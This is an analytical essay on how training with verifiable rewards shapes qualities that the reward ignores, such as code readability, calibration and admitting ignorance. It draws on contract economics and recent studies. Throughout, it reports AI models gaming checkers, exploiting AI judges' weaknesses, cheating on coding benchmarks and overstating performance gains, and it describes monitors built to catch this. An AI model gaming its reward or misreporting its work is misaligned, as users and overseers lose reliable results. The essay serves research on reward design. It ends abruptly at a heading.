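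In one of Moya and colleagues' experiments with a language model, the reward rose while correctness fell. They assume that the checker accepts every correct answer. In that case the tilt would make every correct answer more likely, so it can't produce this result. By contrast, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a pattern much closer to the tilt. Zhang trained small coding models on tests that let some wrong programs through. These programs appeared at about their long-run rate from the first steps and didn't become more common over 400 steps. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger model trained for longer might well learn new ways to pass.

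The formula averages over everything the starting model could produce, but training uses only the outputs that are sampled. Training can't reward a clean solution that is never sampled, and a messy one may come to dominate because it happened to be sampled early.

Details of the algorithm can matter too. A random reward has no covariance with any quality, so the tilt predicts no change on average. Yet random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), researchers disagree about whether the cause was a step in the algorithm that amplifies the model's existing habits, earlier exposure to the test questions, or the strength of the model. The gains mostly disappeared on a newer test, and other model families improved little or got worse. The covariance gives a reasonable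 first guess about how a quality that isn't rewarded will change, but a developer would still have to measure that quality during training.

### Incomplete contracts and implied terms

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued in 2018 that researchers should treat a reward function as an incomplete contract. People who write contracts or reward functions can't foresee every situation, find it a lot of work to cover the ones they do foresee, and can't measure some of what they care about. They may also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to revise the terms later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that wrong rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applied the argument to language models, where a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of prompt and response.

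Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought the most important lesson came from law rather than economics. Suppose a worker is paid for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase because law and custom supply implied terms, and the worker would be blamed or charged for breaking it. A robot with the same reward would knock it over. They therefore wanted AI systems to be able to consult the norms that fill the gaps in human contracts.

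This example applies somewhat differently to language models. A robot that learns only from a reward for boxes learns nothing about vases, but a language model starts from a great deal of human writing, including code with helpful comments and complaints about code without them. It may therefore already follow many implied terms before this training begins. In the tilt, training preserves this behavior to the extent that the passing outputs show it. In model B, training makes the behavior more common, and in model A, training removes much of it.

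### When an incomplete goal does unlimited harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes when an incomplete goal is certain to do harm. In the paper's model, people value several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot receives a goal that includes only some of these attributes.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content, where people value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the goal includes only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards those two, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the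 other two are at zero. Someone who watched only while the total was rising would have thought the goal was a good one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if such a process settles down, every attribute left out of the goal ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could reduce one of them further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the goal includes. They also proved that total value eventually falls below any given level under two conditions. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, as happens when each attribute brings less and less benefit relative to the resources it uses. The second is that at least one attribute left out of the goal can fall far enough. The example doesn't meet the second condition because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero, so the loss is limited.

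The proofs also assume that the goal always gives more reward for more of any attribute it includes. A pass-or-fail reward doesn't meet this assumption, because once a program passes all its tests, it earns 1, and making it less readable earns nothing extra. So the theorem gives no reason to expect plain pass-or-fail training to minimize readability. It applies better when the developer rewards speed or brevity, since a program can nearly always be made a little faster or shorter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that people can avoid the loss if the robot leaves attributes outside the goal unchanged, or if people keep revising the goal as conditions change.

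### Does every unevaluated quality suffer?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt Holmström and Milgrom's model of the teacher and prove a broader result, that a trained AI system puts too little effort into every quality its evaluation leaves out.

In their model, the system divides a fixed budget of effort between several qualities. Effort eᵢ produces an amount gᵢ(eᵢ) of quality i, with diminishing returns. (This g is a function, unrelated to the g in the toy examples.) The developer values quality i at wᵢ, but the system behaves as if its weights were

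- γrᵢ + (1 − γ)wᵢ for a quality that the evaluation covers, where rᵢ is the weight it has in the reward;
- (1 − γ)wᵢ for a quality that the evaluation leaves out.

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the evaluation signal (Wang and Huang write λ). Qualities left out of the signal keep only the fraction 1 − γ of their true weight, and all the others keep a larger fraction. Since the budget is fixed, effort moves away from the omitted qualities.

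The proof is correct, but "too little" means less than in the best possible division of the same budget, not less than before training. Model B's clean code could rise from 54 to 75 per cent and still fall short of that ideal.

The result also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the system has a fixed budget of effort. If it could use as much effort as it liked, with the same penalty for each unit, effort on readability would depend only on the weight given to readability, and a larger reward for passing tests wouldn't reduce it. A fixed budget is a reasonable assumption when answers reach a length limit, but less so when tokens carry no penalty and there is room to spare.

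The other assumption is that each quality takes separate effort. Suppose instead that clear structure is a by-product of the work that makes programs pass, so both qualities equal √e₁, while documentation takes separate effort and equals √e₃. The developer values all three equally, and the best division puts 80 per cent of effort into the shared work and 20 per cent into documentation. If the effective weights are 5 for passing and 0.5 for each of the others, the shared work gets about 99 per cent and documentation about 1 per cent. Clear structure then ends up about 11 per cent above its ideal level, although nobody evaluates it. Wang and Huang acknowledge that an unevaluated quality can benefit in this way and argue that some under-investment will remain. Documentation is still under-invested in here, but their argument is weaker than their theorem, which covers every unevaluated quality.

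### Counting dimensions

Wang and Huang attribute the distortion to evaluations that cover only some dimensions of quality. They expect it to get worse as AI agents use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If a fifth of all pairs interact, 10 tools create at least 19 dimensions of quality and 100 tools create at least 1,090. One check per tool would cover about half of the dimensions with 10 tools and about 9 per cent with 100.

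One reply is that a single test of the finished task could cover many interactions at once. Wang and Huang answer that a single score gives feedback in only one dimension, however complicated the evaluator is, and so loses the most information. But if the score equalled the developer's true value, w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ and so on, maximising it would produce exactly the division of effort that the developer wants. Separate scores for nearly every quality could still distort that division substantially if their weights were wrong.

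The harm depends on whether the score rewards each quality in proportion to its true value, so the number of dimensions isn't enough to predict it. No real checker gets these proportions exactly right, and the work of an agent with 100 tools is surely harder to check than that of an agent with 10. But a good test of the final result may cover much more than you'd expect from the number of dimensions.

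Wang and Huang also define a distortion index, D, that developers can use to predict which qualities will get too much effort. D is a quality's effective weight divided by its true weight. They say that if all qualities have the same production function, an evaluated quality with D above 1 gets more effort than it should.

This is wrong in general. Let each quality be the square root of the effort put into it, and let there be three qualities with true weights of 1. The ideal division gives each a third of the effort. Now set γ = 0.5 and let the reward put weights of 1.2 and 9 on the first two qualities and leave out the third. The effective weights are 1.1, 5 and 0.5. With square roots, effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight:

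| Quality | D | Ideal share of effort | Actual share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 33% | 5% |
| 2 | 5 | 33% | 94% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 1% |

Quality 1 has a D above 1, but its share of effort falls from 33 to about 5 per cent because quality 2 takes nearly the whole budget. In this example, a quality gets too much effort only if its D exceeds about 2.97, the root mean square of the three values. A developer who relied on the threshold of 1 might conclude that quality 1 was getting too much effort and lower its reward instead of raising it.

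## What happens to unrewarded quality in trained AI models

If a third of the programs a trained model writes are readable (the figures here are invented), training may have lowered that share or raised it. Measuring the same model before and after training would show which. Testing whether readability fell because the reward ignored it also requires training the same starting model a second time with readability in the reward. If the share of readable programs was 50 per cent at the start, 33 per cent after training on tests alone and 55 per cent after training on tests and readability, the missing reward explains the fall. If it was 20 per cent at the start and the other figures were the same, training on tests alone improved readability, and rewarding readability too would have improved it further.

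Most studies of AI-written code only compare finished models with human programmers or with each other. They can show that a particular quality is low, but not how training affected it.

### Changes that pass the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model solves a problem if its code change passes hidden tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the best system had reached 97 per cent by September 2026. But *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) cites a study in which project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would have rejected roughly half of those that passed.

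In that study, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes by models from 2024 and 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The researchers also included 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these, so the researchers divided each model's approval rate by that figure. An approval rate of 34 per cent, for example, became 50 per cent. After this adjustment, approval was on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points before it.

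The maintainers rejected changes because they were badly written, broke other code, or didn't fix the problem. Better tests could have caught many of the broken programs, just as more frequent inspections could have caught the missing medical treatment in the contract prisons. Poor style, like the guards' manner with inmates, is hard to test for. The newer models in the study did better on style. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, though GPT-5 was clearly weaker on it than Anthropic's models.

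The researchers don't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer as a human programmer would, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, but they ignored missing tests, which made the review more lenient. Approval seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that estimate had a standard error of 5.5, and the difference mostly vanished when the researchers kept only the best model of each period.

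Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models kept failing. At least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the problem description, so correct solutions that used any other name failed. A model trained on such tests would be rewarded for guessing or remembering names, which does not help users.

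### Code that the tests don't need

Goel and colleagues checked whether changes contain more code than they need. They took 7,660 successful changes by 18 recent models, split each into blocks, removed the blocks one at a time and reran the tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. But 61 per cent of the extra edits were to tests and 13 per cent to documentation. On average, about 11 per cent of the code blocks in a model's change were unneeded, slightly less than the 14 per cent in the developers' changes.

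The benchmark doesn't reward the added tests, because it resets the test files before grading, yet four in five of the models' changes edited a test file. When Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in the finished code, the models' tests caught 68 per cent of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46 per cent. So models can do useful work that a particular checker ignores, presumably because they learned the habit from human code or from some other part of their training.

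The comparison with developers is less secure. The tests count a third of all the developers' blocks as unneeded, mostly in the bigger changes, probably more because the tests overlook what some blocks do than because developers write unneeded code. A stricter check also compares how the program behaves with and without each block. By that check, the models do 4.5 points worse than developers instead of 2.3 points better, but it treats the developers' version as correct, so it can hardly find fault with developers. Some models may also have seen the original fixes. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the developers' fix or details of the task description for some problems.

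On DeepSWE, a second benchmark with longer tasks, models that solved more tasks left more unneeded code, with a rank correlation of −0.59. This could reflect a trade-off between passing and tidiness, or it could arise because the better models also solve harder tasks, which may require messier changes. Goel and colleagues found no such pattern on SWE-bench Verified. A correlation between models from different companies also can't show how training changed any one of them.

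### Speed-ups that nobody measured

Ordinary tests check whether a program gives the right result, and seldom how fast it does so. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 changes that AI agents had proposed to make open-source software faster. They reran 30 that the projects had accepted, all of which included changes to tests:

| Result | Number of accepted changes |
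|---|---|
| Delivered the speed-up | 18 |
| Faster, but by less than claimed | 3 |
| No significant gain, or slower | 9 |

Fourteen of the 30 changes also altered what the program did on inputs the tests didn't cover. With so small a sample, the true share that delivered could be anywhere from about 42 to 75 per cent.

Maintainers seem to have relied on reputation. They accepted 70 per cent of an agent's changes in projects where it had a good record, and 31 to 37 per cent where it didn't. Qi and colleagues found no sign that tests or measurements made acceptance more likely. The Swedish municipalities also chose care firms partly by reputation, but they had years to see how the residents fared. An agent's record mainly shows that people accepted its earlier changes, and they may not have measured those either.

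Human programmers aren't much better at this. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 performance changes by agents with 1,130 by people. Projects accepted 54.4 per cent of the agents' changes and 73.3 per cent of the human ones. Among changes that offered some evidence of a benefit, only about half in either group reported a measurement (50.9 and 52.4 per cent). A model that learned programming from human code could easily have picked up this habit before anyone trained it on tests.

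### What happens after a change is accepted

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), a large study, found that the code of some agents held up better than human code. It tracked changes to public projects for 90 days after the projects accepted them. Projects reverted 6.1 per cent of the changes by OpenAI's Codex, 11.5 per cent of those by people and 14.5 per cent of those by Devin, another coding agent. The rates for the three other agents were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. Changes by agents were also less likely than human changes to contain a suspicious security pattern, such as a password written into the code (2.9 per cent compared with 4.6), although the rate for one agent, Claude Code, was 9.5 per cent.

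The tasks were not assigned at random, so people may well have given Codex small, clearly specified jobs and kept the awkward ones for themselves. Claude Code's changes were about eight times as long as those of the other agents, so they contained more code in which a suspicious pattern could appear. Kraishan also identified reverts from the messages attached to later changes to the same file. This method misses code that someone rewrote without mentioning it in the message, and it may sometimes count the reversal of a different change. Ninety days is also a short time, since code that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble until somebody has to extend it.

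Kadam tested 13 current models and found that the more capable ones wrote more maintainable and more secure code, but not more efficient code. If training on tests always reduced the qualities that the tests ignored, maintainability and security should have declined. They may have improved because they go together with correctness or because developers rewarded them separately, and comparing different companies' models can't show which. But security is still poor. In one benchmark, leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks.

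### The same model under different rewards

Experiments that train one model in several ways could settle much of this, but few measure enough qualities. Kadam's review covers 628 studies that proposed ways to improve AI-written code, and only 70 of them measured any quality other than the one they targeted.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports one of the more useful experiments, which compared training runs that differed only in their reward. All the runs started from the same saved version of a coding agent and used the same problems, number of updates and number of attempts. The experiment measured both the share of problems solved and the precision of the agent's own checks on its code.

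| Reward | Problems solved | Precision of the agent's checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Correct solutions and verification | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| The same, with credit for individual checks | 43.0% | 41.7% |
| The same, with less weight on correct solutions | 38.9% | 43.2% |

Rewarding verification raised precision by about ten points without reducing the number of problems solved. The reward also had to go to the right checks. When the same total credit was shuffled among the checks, precision was only 31.5 per cent.

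In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, the two tasks look like complements in the first three rows, where better checking accompanies more solved problems. In the last row they compete, with precision 1.5 points higher and the solve rate about 4 points lower. The reward clearly affects this quality. But all four rows describe the agent after training, so they don't show that rewarding correct solutions alone made its checks worse. That reward may have improved them, but less than the other rewards did.

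Zhang varied the accuracy of the checker instead. An earlier audit of two public sets of training problems had found that 25 to 28.5 per cent of the audited problems had tests that accepted at least one wrong solution. Zhang trained the same small models on faulty tests and on repaired ones, and fixed the main analysis in advance. The wrong programs didn't become more common as training on the faulty tests went on, so a faulty checker isn't always enough to make a model worse.

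A reward for quality can also go wrong. Kadam's review describes models that learned to write trivial code because a single automatic measure of quality favored it. If a training run rewarded readability and the readability score rose, someone would still have to check, by another measure, that the programs had become easier to read.

### Admitting ignorance

If a checker marks answers only as right or wrong, "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, admitting ignorance five times and guessing three times, once correctly. The average reward is 0.125, so the correct guess gets a weight of 0.875, while the two wrong guesses and the five admissions get −0.125 each. The weights add up to 0.625 for guessing and −0.625 for admitting ignorance.

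A developer has to look at outputs to learn whether readable ones tend to pass, but can tell from the grading rule alone that admissions of ignorance don't. An admission always scores 0, so if a share P of the answers are admissions and the average reward is E[r], the covariance between admitting ignorance and reward is −P·E[r]. This is negative unless the model never admits ignorance or every guess fails, in which case it is zero.

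A developer can change this by subtracting c points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p)c on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1 the model should guess when it is more than 50 per cent sure, and with c = 3 when it is more than 75 per cent sure.

Another method is to have the model state its confidence q along with each answer, and to subtract a penalty of (q − 1)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. The average reward is then

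p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²,

which is highest at q = p. A model with a 60 per cent chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it reports 60 per cent, and only 0.20 if it claims to be certain. At q = p the reward comes to p², so the model still gains by becoming more accurate. The checker can't see what the model knows, but it can make honesty pay on average, using only the answer and the stated confidence.

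*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens without such a term by comparing ordinary chat models with reasoning models of the same family on factual questions. Some of the reasoning models learned by reinforcement learning, and others by imitating the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. The paper measures accuracy and calibration error only on questions that all the compared models attempted. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, so lower is better.

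| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, imitating R1 | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, imitating R1 | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3, ordinary | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
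| DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

In every model family, the reasoning models left far fewer questions unanswered. The counts are comparable only within a family, because the number of questions differed between families. This is good evidence that the training made models attempt more questions, but "not attempted" covers any reply without a recognisable answer, so some of those replies may have been garbled rather than admissions of ignorance.

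It is weaker evidence that the reward was the cause. The models that imitated R1 never received a right-or-wrong reward, yet the drop in questions they left unanswered was about as large. They may have copied a habit that R1 had learned from such a reward. Or they may have learned from thousands of worked solutions that questions should be answered, in which case solutions written by people could have the same effect. Training the same starting model with and without credit for admitting ignorance would help separate these explanations.

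Calibration got worse in the 14B models, barely changed in the 32B model trained by reinforcement learning, and improved a great deal from DeepSeek-V3 to R1. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 from the same base model, but their training differed in more than the reward, so something other than the reward may have caused the improvement. Still, it shows that calibration can improve along with accuracy.

When a model stops saying it doesn't know, its benchmark score can be misleading. Suppose a model attempts 50 questions out of 100 and gets 20 right. After training, it attempts 95, gets the same 20 right and guesses 5 more correctly. Its score rises from 20 to 25, but its wrong answers rise from 30 to 70. Tu and colleagues therefore want researchers to report unanswered questions and calibration alongside accuracy, give trained and untrained models the same number of attempts, and check whether the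 test questions were in the model's training data. They found that several well-known gains shrank considerably or disappeared under these conditions. If training improves models less than people thought, a given loss of some other quality is harder to justify.

Tu and colleagues describe a similar problem with instructions. Several studies found that models trained to reason at length became worse at following instructions about format and other constraints. Another study found that models got better at following precise instructions when the reward covered them. Together these results suggest that the reward matters, but they come from different models and tests. Tu and colleagues also stress that such side effects are not inevitable or unique to verifiable rewards.

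### Charging for tokens

Under the length penalty described earlier, only correct answers pay for their tokens. With a charge of 0.1 per thousand tokens, consider a model that can spend 500 more tokens checking a 2,000-token answer. Suppose that the check raises the chance of a correct answer by 4 percentage points:

| | Average reward without the check | Average reward with the check |
|---|---|---|
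| Easy problem, 80% correct without the check | 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.640 | 0.84 × 0.75 = 0.630 |
| Hard problem, 30% correct without the check | 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.240 | 0.34 × 0.75 = 0.255 |

Because the length penalty applies only to correct answers, training would remove the check on easy problems and keep it on hard ones. Without the penalty, the check would increase reward on both. Removing the check would hurt users who are willing to wait a few seconds longer for an answer that is right 84 per cent of the time instead of 80, even though correctness is the one thing the checker measures.

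Training with GRPO can strongly discourage a 20-token comment for the next programmer, even though the comment lowers the reward by only 0.002, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. If all eight answers in a group pass and are identical except that four include the comment, those four get a weight of −1 and the others get 1. Right and wrong answers get the same weights when half of a group passes. Without the division, the weights would be 0.001 and −0.001. In a real group, the answers differ in length for many other reasons, which dilutes the effect. Even so, the pressure to leave things out should be strongest on problems that the model already solves every time, because only length then affects the reward.

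Shorter reasoning doesn't always reduce quality. Kadam describes research which found that GRPO has a bias towards longer outputs, especially wrong ones, and that reasoning models spend a lot of computation on simple problems for little benefit. In another study, coding models often did just as well on standard tasks with somewhat fewer reasoning steps. Cutting those steps is like improving the shift rota. The model that predicts search queries lost its reasoning too quickly under pressure to be brief, which is closer to using inexperienced guards.

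Shorter reasoning also affects people other than the user. According to Tu and colleagues, written reasoning helps developers audit a model for unsafe behavior, so auditing may become harder when the model writes less of it. But long reasoning makes it easier for outsiders to reconstruct confidential prompts and personal details, so penalizing tokens might improve privacy even though no one rewarded it.

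Researchers could fairly easily test what a length penalty removes by training copies of the same model under penalties of different strengths and counting the comments, warnings and checks in their outputs. Kadam knows of no direct measurement that answers even the simpler question of whether models that reason at length also write longer code.

### Tasks that no program can score

Some work, such as choosing a research question, has no useful checker, and models are weaker at it. The standard explanation, given in *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, an essay on the website LessWrong, is that training on verifiable rewards favors tasks where good and bad outputs are easy to tell apart. That would explain slower progress on other tasks, but it doesn't imply a decline like the one in teachers' attention to curiosity when a school pays for test scores.

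METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, included some of this work in its November 2026 update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models are improving both on tasks that a program can check and on tasks that are hard to score. In one task, models had to design a new test of AI abilities that METR could use. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year earlier METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar", but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar".

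According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Meanwhile, the length of tasks models could complete, measured by how long they take a person, was doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on work with checkable answers. Faisal adds that OpenAI's models did worse on jobs its own employees gave them than on METR's original, more easily checked tasks.

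METR tested models on only a few tasks that required judgment, so its results are weak evidence of how fast models are improving at such tasks. The results are still evidence against the idea that training on verifiable rewards makes models worse at everything a program can't score. But newer models also differ from older ones in size, data and other kinds of training, any of which could have offset some harm from the rewards.

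## Ways to protect quality that is not priced

Governments have several ways to protect qualities that their contracts don't pay for. Most of these have some counterpart that developers can use in AI training, though the counterpart may work for a different reason or fail in different cases.

### Weaker incentives

A government worried about quality can lower b, the contractor's share of each extra dollar of cost. This is the best policy in the Laffont–Tirole model for services that customers can't judge in advance. The government gives up some savings, and gets no improvement in quality if the contractor doesn't care about quality at all.

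A developer can weaken the incentive by penalising the model for moving away from where it started. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) gives the usual form, in which training maximises

E[r] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀),

where p₀ is the starting model, p is the trained one, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart their output probabilities are. The exact solution is the tilt described earlier, with η = 1/β, so a larger β only stops the model sooner on the path it would have followed anyway. Model A, whose clean programs tended to fail, wrote 46 per cent clean code before training and 25 per cent once every output passed. With β = 1.23 it would stop at 60 per cent passing and 39 per cent clean, and with β = 0.56 at 80 and 32 per cent. The developer can choose a point on this path but can't leave it.

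Developers often use much smaller penalties. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 on models trained to please an AI judge. A stronger judge's scores showed that the models exploited the first judge's weaknesses to a similar extent at every weight. The tilt may explain this, because with β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, training can multiply the odds of a top-scoring output by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to one that scores 0. A top-scoring exploit that started as one output in 10,000 would grow to more than two thirds of outputs if all the others scored 0. Some developers leave the penalty out, as in the experiments in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026).

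Periodically replacing p₀ with the current model seems to work better than leaving it fixed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that these resets beat both a constant penalty and one that shrank over time. Its explanation is that a reset keeps the model close to the good outputs found in the previous round of training.

Stopping training early is a cruder method, and the developer needs a second measure of quality to know when to stop. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a model on medical questions with a cheap AI judge and graded it every 20 steps with a better judge that cost 20 times as much. The model's score from the better judge rose to 31.2 per cent at step 240 and then declined, while its score from the cheap judge climbed to 72 per cent.

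In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a signal for when to stop training that doesn't require a second judge. They showed a model the grading criteria, let it answer, and measured how much less likely it would have been to give those answers without seeing the criteria. This gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where a panel of stronger judges gave its highest scores. But early stopping helps only if quality rises before it falls, so it wouldn't help Model A, whose clean code becomes rarer from the first step.

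### Paying for more of the quality

If a court can verify a quality, the buyer can add it to the contract. *Dynamic Regulation of Quality* (Auray, Mariotti and Moizeau, 2007) reports that British regulators adjusted water companies' price limits according to performance indicators and compensated energy distributors in a similar way.

Some prison contracts include bonuses for results. *Aligning Profit with Outcomes in Private Prison Procurement* (Dupuis and Sharp, 2024), from a think tank that campaigns for such contracts, reports that the GEO Group received $2 million for lower reoffending at Ravenhall in Australia in 2019. The payment doesn't show that the bonus changed how the company ran the prison. If a prison releases 500 people a year and a quarter of them reoffend, chance alone will typically move the rate by about 2 percentage points, so a bonus for a small improvement would partly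 reward luck. It also wouldn't reward good treatment of inmates who were never going to reoffend.

Developers usually price more dimensions with a rubric, a list of written criteria for each prompt. An AI judge marks each criterion k as met (sₖ = 1) or not met (sₖ = 0), and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

R = Σwₖsₖ / Σwₖ.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared rubric-based rewards with rewards from a judge that gives each answer a single overall mark. Rubrics improved scores by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, and up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so the larger gain mainly shows that the model got better at meeting written criteria, which may or may not mean better advice.

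Mahmoud and colleagues found two ways such training goes wrong. The first is that the judge credits answers that don't meet a criterion, for instance when an answer contains only one of two required facts. With a weak judge on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three members of the stronger panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With a better judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

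Using the better judge didn't fix the flaws in the rubric, though. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about 1 point for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

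About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9 per cent to checking facts and penalising things it should avoid. Prison contracts have a similar bias, because meals and training hours are easier to list than all the ways a guard can mistreat someone. Mahmoud and colleagues don't claim to have proved that this imbalance caused the decline. They also used AI models as judges and trained each version only once.

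Yang and colleagues tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step, much as an inspector might check different items on each visit. For their largest model, this raised the average score that the better judge gave to science answers late in training from 50.4 to as much as 57.4 per cent. The score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric. Ignoring criteria at random doesn't reward any quality that the rubric leaves out, which may explain why it slowed the decline without preventing it.

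For code, a developer can keep the tests and use quality only to choose among the programs that pass. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, did this at the Chinese company Xiaomi. Their AI grader inspects all the attempts at a task and ranks the passing ones on five criteria, including whether they make unnecessary changes and follow the conventions of the existing code. Each passing attempt gets a factor f between 0 and 1, and its weight in training becomes

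(1 − r̄) · f / f̄,

where f̄ is the average factor of the passing attempts. In the earlier example, three of eight versions of a function passed, and each got a weight of 0.625. If the grader gives them factors of 1, 0.85 and 0.2, the weights become 0.91, 0.78 and 0.18. The total is unchanged, and failing versions still get −0.375. A model therefore can't earn anything with tidy code that does nothing.

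At step 28, the model trained this way solved 62 per cent of the tasks on DeepSWE, while a model trained on tests alone solved 50 per cent, down from 58.5 per cent eight steps earlier. The first model's code also scored higher for quality, at 4.03 out of 5 compared with 3.70. But the scores came from an AI model that applied the same five criteria to 30 tasks, and programmers might have judged the code differently. Kadam found no well-documented study that took its reward from a model trained to recognise maintainable code and then measured maintainability independently.

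A developer can also grade how an agent works. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists criteria such as whether the agent ran the relevant existing tests after a fix. Stockholm similarly required nurses with the right degree. Both approaches check for something that usually accompanies good work, but a contractor or model can supply it without doing good work.

### Checking a sample

Inspection deters a contractor from cutting quality if the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the saving. If a company saves $100,000 by leaving staff posts empty and has a one in ten chance of getting caught, the penalty must be more than $1 million to deter it. Real penalties can be smaller than the saving itself, as auditors suspected at Reeves County.

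Similar arithmetic applies to a model. Suppose that a bad output always passes the checker, while an honest attempt passes with probability p. An inspector catches a bad output with probability d and gives it a score of −F. Bad outputs then score worse than honest attempts on average only if

(1 − d) − dF < p.

If honest attempts pass 30 per cent of the time and the inspector examines one output in twenty, the penalty F has to exceed 13. A company might go bankrupt before paying a fine of thirteen times its fee. GRPO also limits the penalty on a model, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. In a group of eight, no output can get a weight below −√7, or about −2.65, however low its score.

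People can't inspect nearly enough outputs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the developers of the Qwen models, compares ways to check them. Tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to fool, but they cover little of what users want. AI judges cover more, but a model that keeps improving learns to fool them. Expert reviewers cover a lot and are hard to fool, but there are too few of them to score a whole training run.

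Developers therefore use AI models to check for cheating. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that examined programs after they passed the tests and gave zero reward to those it classified as cheating. The Qwen team combined an AI judge of task quality with monitoring of the agent's behavior. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that its agent solved by cheating fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent, while the share solved legitimately rose from 40 to 61 per cent.

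These inspectors looked for conduct such as copying a published fix, which is closer to Esmor's missing training than to its warehouse guards. It is much less clear when untidy code becomes bad enough to penalise, and an AI inspector may judge it differently from the people who maintain the program. A developer can find such differences with a few human reviews, but these will miss rare mistakes.

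### Requiring permission

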